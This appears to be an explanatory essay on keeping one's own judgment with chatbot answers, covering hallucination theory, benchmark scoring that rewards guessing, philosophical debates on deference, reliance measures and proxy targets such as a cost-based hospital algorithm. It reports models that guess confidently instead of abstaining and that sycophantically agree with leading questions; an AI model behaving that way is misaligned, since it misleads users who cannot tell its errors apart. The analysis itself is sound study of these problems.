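# Teaching people to keep their own judgment when an AI gives a confident answer

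## Why chatbots sound sure, and what relying on them means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to come in the same even tone, so the person who asked has to decide whether to accept, check, change or reject each reply, or leave the question open. Judgment here means making that decision for reasons one can state. Psychologists, doctors and teachers have studied how well people do this when working with a machine and whether instruction helps. To follow their work, readers need to know how chatbots come to make confident errors and a few terms for what people do with the answers.

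### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The model writes one token at a time, and a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The chatbot picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete.

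Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant and try, among other things, to reduce false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", even if every document in the collection is true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

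Their reasoning depends on the difference between patterns and isolated facts. Spelling and grammar recur in every document, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in one obituary or nowhere. When the text so far ends in "was born on", the model still has to assign probabilities to what comes next, and a date fits. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. A reader who sees one date can't tell that the model may have spread its probability thinly over many. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy because it comes from patterns repeated throughout the training text, while the fact may appear there only once.

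The paper turns this intuition into a theorem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one kind from the other. The share of errors that a pretrained model generates is then at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid replies divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

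Under the theorem, a finished product can still avoid these errors. A program that looked up a fixed set of facts and printed "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. We still need to explain why post-training has not made models say "I don't know" more often.

Readers also contribute to the problem, because until recently they could assume that a person had written any long, responsive, well-formed prose. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people take the form of the language as evidence of an understanding mind. They call this illusion "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing one is talking to a program may not prevent the illusion, and that better performance could strengthen it. Their paper is a review with a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment.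 Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, describe a pilot study that provides a little direct evidence from classrooms. Students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and one wrote in its favour, "It gave a detailed response." The pilot provides an example of this reaction but cannot show how common it is.

### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering never does worse, however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns no more than a mistake. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong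 scoring with no credit for abstaining.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to tell the model the price. Pick a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Take *t* = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, a slip.) With a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. With an 80% chance it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering is better. At 75% the two choices tie.

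The usual scoring counts only right answers, which hides how often a model gives wrong ones. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

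The argument establishes that the incentive exists, but it is less certain how much of the problem the scoring explains. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under a different scoring rule to find out whether it would hallucinate less. They did run a smaller test for the version in the journal *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule in each one. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but still far too rarely. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below the zero they would have received for answering "I don't know" to every question.

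The same experiment also shows how scoring models only on right answers can discourage developers from reducing errors. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. That reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced right answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% right to 61%, so a developer who cared only about that percentage would not have used the method.

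Abstaining at the right moments depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident a speaker claims to be and how often they are right. Of 100 answers given as "90% sure", about 90 should be right; if only 70 are, the speaker is overconfident. Similarly, rain should fall on about three in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance. A speaker can be well calibrated without knowing much, however. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

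Pretrained models often do well on this measure. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, and they note that post-training can make a model less calibrated. But these probabilities are internal to the model, and the sentence a user reads in a chat window may give no sign of them.

### Terms for what people do with an answer

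Suppose the treasurer of a small club asks a chatbot whether the club must register for sales tax. Accepting a wrong answer would be *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one would be *under-reliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. All three terms describe how a decision turned out, so researchers can measure them only when they know the right answer.

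A person can do well on appropriate reliance without any skill. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, someone who accepts every answer will make the appropriate choice 95 times in 100. That person lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A lesson that only makes people warier can reduce overreliance but raise under-reliance by the same amount, leaving discrimination unchanged.

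*Automation bias*, a term rooted in research on aircraft cockpits, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The treasurer would normally have opened the tax office's website, but does not bother because a reply is already on the screen. This is automation bias even if the reply is right, whereas overreliance requires a wrong one.

*Cognitive offloading* is a broader term for handing part of a mental task to a tool, as people do with calculators and shopping lists. It implies no fault. A treasurer who has the chatbot find the relevant page of the tax rules, and then reads the page, has offloaded the search but still makes the decision.

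In *cognitive surrender*, a person also hands over the decision. The researchers Shaw and Nave, who have studied it in experiments, use the term for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. It is close to automation bias, in which a person fails to look for evidence. A treasurer who pastes a chatbot's reply straight into the club's accounts has probably done both, and an observer who sees only the final answer cannot tell them apart.

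*Sycophancy* is a fault in the model, a tendency to agree with the user. If the treasurer types "we're exempt, aren't we?" and the chatbot wrongly agrees because of the phrasing, the same model might have answered a neutral question correctly. An invented birthday has a different cause, which is that the model lacked the information. Developers measure the two faults separately. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its Sonnet 5 model did markedly better on both than Sonnet 4.6. Because of sycophancy, a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence for anything the user has already hinted at.

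### How often leading models are wrong

By late 2026, the best models could answer questions that most specialists couldn't answer outside their own field. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The exam is one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, so the remaining 25.8% includes both false answers and admissions of ignorance, which are very different to a user.

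A better measure for this purpose comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. It tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right.

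The benchmark also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can estimate roughly how often each model is wrong. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46. With 68 right answers per hundred questions, that implies about 22 wrong answers and about 10 partial answers or abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which implies about 59 right and 5 wrong, with the rest partial or blank. The Claude model therefore gets more questions right, but about one in four of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in thirteen for Carbon. These questions are deliberately hard, and error rates on everyday ones should be much lower.

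Models have improved quickly over the past year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that the best models scored only slightly above zero on the first version of the test, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Guessing has not declined as steadily. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it failed to get right, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Claude Opus 5's rate also rose, by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% suggests that guessing is partly a choice by developers and not a fixed limit of the technology.

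Fewer errors are good for users, but the errors that remain can be harder to catch, partly because people encounter them less often. Someone who checks ten answers from a system that is wrong a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the system is wrong one time in fifty, the chance is 18%, and most people who run the same check will conclude that the system is reliable.

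The kinds of errors change too. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the weak spots of the newest models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Anthropic's safety report on the 5.2 models, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with expert teams. Its examples are citing literature that is only shallowly relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. These failures are harder to catch than a wrong date, which anyone can look up, because a reader has to know the field to notice that a real, correctly cited paper is beside the point.

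When errors are rare, checking a suspicious answer is also less likely to find one, even if the user is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a user might doubt 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a system gets 25% of 1,000 answers wrong, this user doubts 275, of which 200 are wrong. If it gets 2% wrong, the user doubts 114, of which only 16 are wrong. About six out of seven checks then find no error, so a sensible person may well stop checking and accept all 20 wrong answers.

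## When to defer to a machine and when to keep one's own view

A person who stops checking a system that is right 98 times in 100 may be making a sensible choice. Long before chatbots, philosophers debated whether a layperson should weigh an expert's opinion or simply adopt it. Some hold that anyone who knows the expert is more reliable should adopt it, and their reasoning applies to machines with little change.

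### The argument for deference

The argument has four steps:

1. The aim is a true answer.
2. On questions of this kind, the machine is right more often than the person.
3. If the person mixes in their own weaker reasons, the result will be right less often than the machine's answer alone.
4. So the machine's answer should replace the person's reasons and not merely be added to them.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim that mixing one's own judgment with an authority's is worse than simply deferring. The argument comes from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, who was explaining when people should obey an authority, and is quoted in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018). Raz considers someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight. Her error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where she sides with it, but stays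 the same where she still contradicts it. She can therefore match the authority's accuracy only by siding with it every time.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the machine will be right on 27 of those. If the person keeps her own view in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell when she is right, she will get 80 questions right, compared with 90 if she always defers.

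In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from what people do to what they believe. She calls the replacement of one's own reasons "pre-emption". In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that a person should treat someone else's belief this way when they conscientiously judge that adopting it is more likely to lead them to the truth than working the matter out themselves. The authority need not be a person, and she gives satellite navigation as an example. She also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

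Deference on this scale seems to conflict with the ideal Immanuel Kant set out in his 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?* He urged people to use their own understanding without another's direction, and he blamed laziness and cowardice for their failure to do so. Zagzebski denies that Kant's work supports relying only on oneself. In her view, people who govern themselves well will sometimes defer, because they want the truth and will sometimes find that someone else is better placed to get it. People who defer still decide whom to trust, on which questions and for how long. If they can give reasons for those decisions, they are exercising judgment even when they accept an answer they could not have worked out.

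### Whether an answer replaces reasons or joins them

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony as evidence alongside everything else we know. Jurors do this when each side calls its own expert. She argues that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against outrageous claims. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word displaces all her other evidence, she can no longer recognise that the claim is absurd.

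Zagzebski answers with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the doctor's authority less than her own belief that nobody should take so many pills, so she stops regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient has weighed the doctor's word against her background knowledge, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

Lackey also proposes policies for improving on constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. Only the first is guaranteed to do better. In the example above, the machine was right in about 79% of the disagreements, so the person gains by overruling it only if she can identify a group of disagreements in which it is wrong more than half the time. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a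 narrower form of pre-emption, in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Once defenders of pre-emption allow exceptions, they and their critics will often recommend the same behaviour, and the practical difficulty is getting people to recognise the exceptions.

A person who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgment and at least avoid a false belief. Zagzebski reports this objection from the philosopher Arnon Keren, who contrasts belief with Raz's example of an investor who must either sell a share or hold it. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, so the layperson should do so when the expert does. Her reply works better for a careful doctor than for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models abstain far too rarely, so a user who suspends judgment only when the chatbot does will accept many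 guesses.

### Where a good track record falls short

Someone who defers to a machine because it is right more often "on questions of this kind" still has to decide which questions are of the same kind. A chatbot may be excellent on national tax law and poor on one town's exemptions, yet write equally fluently about both. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that a general-purpose model can create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides its weak areas.

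Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, turns this worry into a rule. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

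If a club changed its legal form last month and the chatbot answered without knowing this, the club's treasurer meets the last condition. She can tell the chatbot about the change and ask again. Lange presents the rule as an alternative to pre-emption, because users add the machine's answer to their own reasons. But when none of the conditions holds, the user defers, so the rule differs from pre-emption mainly in how it handles exceptions. The rule also requires information that a chat window seldom provides. Lange notes that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn us about a human expert, and thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference. Narrow tools for reading medical images come close if they have passed rigorous clinical tests.

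A defender of deference can answer that the argument compares the machine with a particular person, not with an absolute standard. A tenant with a legal question at midnight may have no better source than a chatbot, even if nobody has validated it on housing law. That is a reason to prefer its answer to her own guess, though she may also be able to wait until morning and ask a lawyer.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call an AI system an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that it cannot be an expert because expertise requires understanding. According to a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they grant it at most weak authority in certain contexts. In response to a related objection, Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority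 without being an expert, and that something can be both an expert and a scientific instrument. This dispute matters little if the only aim is a true answer, since a navigation system that understands nothing about roads can still be a better guide than the driver.

Sometimes the aim is to understand an answer as well as to get it right. A student who copies a correct proof may learn nothing. Alison Hills and other philosophers of moral testimony distinguish knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Zagzebski accepts that testimony cannot supply moral understanding, but she thinks other people can help someone reach it. Christoph Jäger raises a broader objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). As Lange summarises it, pre-emption cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs and can leave them worse off. Zagzebski replies that people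 keep their old reasons in mind but stop counting them towards the verdict. A student could therefore accept the machine's answer and then study why it is right, but the argument for deference gives her no motive to do so.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that moral and personal questions may have no single correct answer. Someone deciding whether to leave her marriage cannot check how often a chatbot has been right about such decisions, but she can use it to find considerations she has missed and then judge them herself.

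Being responsible for what they tell people gives professionals another reason to think for themselves. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient's scans arrive on her day off. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient this as fact. The diagnosis is true and she has good grounds to believe it, but Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it this way, because she cannot answer the patient's questions or defend the diagnosis. This limits what Matilda may tell the patient on her own authority, but it gives her no reason to doubt her colleague. She could read the scans herself or say whose diagnosis it is. A doctor who passes on an AI system's answer has the same two options.

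A profession also needs people who can notice when the machine fails. Lange argues that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to challenge it. Researchers test for this by taking the AI away. Ibrahim and colleagues add that declining skill could make people worse at judging when to trust the system, which would lead them to rely on it even more. If several hospitals buy the same system, they may all make the same mistake. These are reasons for a hospital to keep its staff in practice, for instance by having them read some scans unaided, but they don't show that a patient benefits when a less accurate doctor overrules the machine.

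### The arithmetic of checking

Whether checking improves accuracy depends on how many errors it repairs and how many right answers it loses. Suppose an AI system answers correctly in a share *a* of cases. The user keeps a share *c* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong answer, the user finds the right one with probability *s*. Together they are right in this share of cases:

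joint accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*rs*

Here *ac* is the share of cases in which the system was right and the user kept its answer, and (1 − *a*)*rs* is the share in which the user corrected an error. Accepting every answer would give an accuracy of *a*, so checking improves accuracy only if the share of right answers the user rejects, 1 − *c*, is smaller than (1 − *a*)*rs*/*a*.

Suppose a user catches half of the system's errors (*r* = 0.5) and fixes 60% of those (*s* = 0.6). If the system is right 70% of the time, 300 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The user rejects 150 of them and fixes 90. The user therefore ends up with more right answers than the system only if they reject fewer than 90 of its 700 right answers, or about 12.9%. If the system is right 95% of the time, 50 answers are wrong and the user fixes 15. The limit drops to 15 of the 950 right answers, or about 1.6%.

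An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests that people may catch fewer than half of an AI's errors. Participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The user from the end of the previous section doubted 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With the same 60% chance of fixing an error, this user raises accuracy from 75% to 79.5% with the weaker system. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same habits lower accuracy to about 89%, because there are too few errors to fix to make up for the right answers lost.

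In these figures, every rejected right answer counts as lost. But someone who doubts a right answer may look it up and return to it, which takes time but does not reduce accuracy. If people return to half of the right answers they reject, the limit at 95% doubles to about 3.2%. Checking the tax office's website is therefore much safer than replacing the chatbot's answer with a guess.

The limit also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 1.6% limit rises to about 16%. A pharmacist checking for dangerous drug interactions can tolerate many more false alarms than someone settling a pub quiz.

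General distrust works much worse than selective doubt. A user who rejects 100 answers from the 95% system at random will, on average, reject 95 right answers and five wrong ones, and will repair three of the five errors. Even if each repair counts ten times as much as each right answer rejected, the user gains 30 and loses 95.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if an AI is right more than half the time, people who cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice can't expect to be more accurate than it is. The proof covers questions with two options, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. In one example, the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice. If they choose at random which advice to follow, they can expect to be right 58% of the time. If they follow the same amount but reject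 exactly the wrong advice, they are right every time. Teaching people to tell right advice from wrong can therefore raise their accuracy, but teaching them to distrust the machine in general usually lowers it.

### Two measures of reliance

Researchers who want to measure discrimination have to deal with agreement. If a person and an AI system both call a hotel review fake, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solved this by having people answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They set aside the cases in which the first answer matched the advice, leaving four outcomes:

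| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |

*Relative AI reliance* measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Only someone who can always tell right advice from wrong can score 1 on both.

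Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, though its overall accuracy was 86%. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was about 30% without highlighting and 39% with it. Relative self-reliance was about 72% without highlighting and 69% with it. The difference in AI reliance was barely statistically significant, and the difference in self-reliance was not significant.

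The 72% is doubtful evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, although the researchers read it that way. People switched in 30% of the cases where they should have, so they kept their first answer against 70% of right advice, about as often as they did against wrong advice. Stubbornness alone could produce that result. In the group with highlighting, people kept their first answer against 61% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice, so the highlighting may have helped them tell the two apart a little.

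Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance, which reflects how often people accept right advice, and relative self-reliance, which reflects how often they keep right answers of their own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important features, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who looked only at relative AI reliance would have called the examples a success and missed the drop in self-reliance.

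Schoeffer and colleagues point out a drawback of asking people to answer twice. Many people at work see the machine's suggestion before they have formed a view, and someone who has committed to a first answer may cling to it. The two measures therefore describe people using AI more deliberately than most users do.

### How people and AI have done together

If people could tell when to defer to an AI and when to trust their own judgment, a person working with an AI should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better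 of the person or the AI alone.

People and AI working together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Some trials with doctors have also found that doctors using an AI did worse than the AI alone.

In each of two tasks from a single experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. But they classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds, even if they kept all its right answers.

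Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, knowing when to doubt a machine about birds depends largely on knowing about birds, and a general lesson in scepticism cannot replace that knowledge. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not vary people's expertise to test it.

Most of those experiments used older systems that sorted images or predicted outcomes. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked small samples by hand. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes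 from only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those people use now.

The average loss is what Raz's reasoning predicts when the machine is stronger and people mix in their own views. But results varied widely between experiments, and how people and AI divided the work seems to have mattered. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI proposed a complete answer and a person made the final choice. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. If it holds up, people may do better to decide beforehand which parts of a task to hand over than to review each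 finished answer for errors. To make that decision, they need to know where the system is reliable.

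## Asking whether an efficient system also serves what matters

A system can do its task reliably and still serve people badly if someone chose the wrong task. People who argue for deferring to a machine assume an agreed aim, which is to get a true answer, and compare who is more likely to reach it. But many requests to a chatbot have no agreed aim. Someone who asks for the best school or weekly schedule leaves open what "best" means, so the chatbot has to choose a meaning before it can answer. Checking the facts and sums in the reply won't show whether it chose the right one.

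### Judging means and judging ends

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational conduct from value-rational conduct. In the first, a person weighs ends, means and side effects to bring about a result. In the second, a person acts on a conviction about what is right in itself, whatever the chances of success. Suppose a son visits his mother every Sunday because the visits keep her well. A scheduling program might find a better way to do that, such as a daily call from a nurse. If he visits because he promised to, the program can't find a better substitute, because a nurse's call wouldn't keep his promise.

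Weber's instrumental rationality includes choosing between competing ends, so it is broader than efficiency. Later critics, including Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, worried that people would take the goal as given and look only for the fastest way to reach it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, separates deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's summary. Deciding is calculation that programmers can ultimately automate, while choosing comes from judgment, which can take in emotions and other things that don't reduce to mathematics. For example, a program can decide which of 40 job applicants has the highest score, but a person has to choose the scoring criteria.

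A University of St Andrews lecture on *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells one of Weizenbaum's examples. Scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. They started by objecting to what the military was doing and ended up offering it another method.

The distinction does not support Weizenbaum's much stronger conclusion, that we should never let computers make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. If a hospital has chosen to help its sickest patients first, and a program finds them more accurately than the staff can, using the program is a good way to carry out that choice. Today's chatbots can also discuss goals at length and remind users of some they had forgotten. But a list of considerations does not settle how much each should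 count in a particular person's life, and that person usually has the best claim to decide.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and value capture

A program's goal must be something it can calculate, and nobody can measure health, learning or friendship directly. Developers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system is built to optimize in place of what people care about. A school may use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and a video site may use minutes watched as a proxy for enjoyment.

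Some proxies stop being good measures once they become targets. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff finish calls quickly, so it pays bonuses for short calls. Staff soon learn to hang up on callers with difficult problems, and call length no longer shows who is good at helping. Benchmarks that count only right answers create a similar risk, because they reward guessing.

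The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what happens when someone with rich and partly unspoken values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and adopts that version in place of their own. For example, a woman buys a step counter to improve her health, and a year later she is walking on an injured foot to reach 10,000 steps. She could see that the counter was serving her badly if she still cared mainly about her health, but once she wants the steps themselves, she has no reason to complain. Nguyen's argument rests on examples, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that people should write down what they want before they see a system's score, so that they have something to compare the score with.

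### A hospital programme that ranked patients by cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for university students of data science in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

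At the hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients in the top 3% of risk scores. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

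The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from predicting how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Those predictions were accurate. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But spending reflects the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. Accurate spending forecasts therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and a hospital that checked the forecasts against its bills would have found little wrong.

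Cost was not a foolish choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, sicker people usually cost more, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
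|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models are defensible by the usual performance measures, but the Black share nearly doubles between the first and the last. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. Under the old target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

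Human review had corrected much less. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and gave the doctors extra information from the patients' records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health, 26.9%. The study does not establish why the doctors corrected so little, but it is a reason not to assume that a person who approves each result will notice a badly chosen goal.

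Unlike in the call centre example of Goodhart's law, nobody had to game the measure here, because spending already understated Black patients' needs before any software used it as a target.

### A care plan with empty evenings

A family can make the same mistake with a chatbot. Suppose three siblings share ten visits a week to their father, who lives alone. A round trip takes 20 minutes in the daytime and 50 in the evening, when there are fewer buses. One sibling asks a chatbot for the plan with the least travelling. It correctly puts all ten visits in the daytime, for a total of 200 minutes. But their father finds the evenings long, and when he is alone he often forgets to take his pills at eight in the evening.

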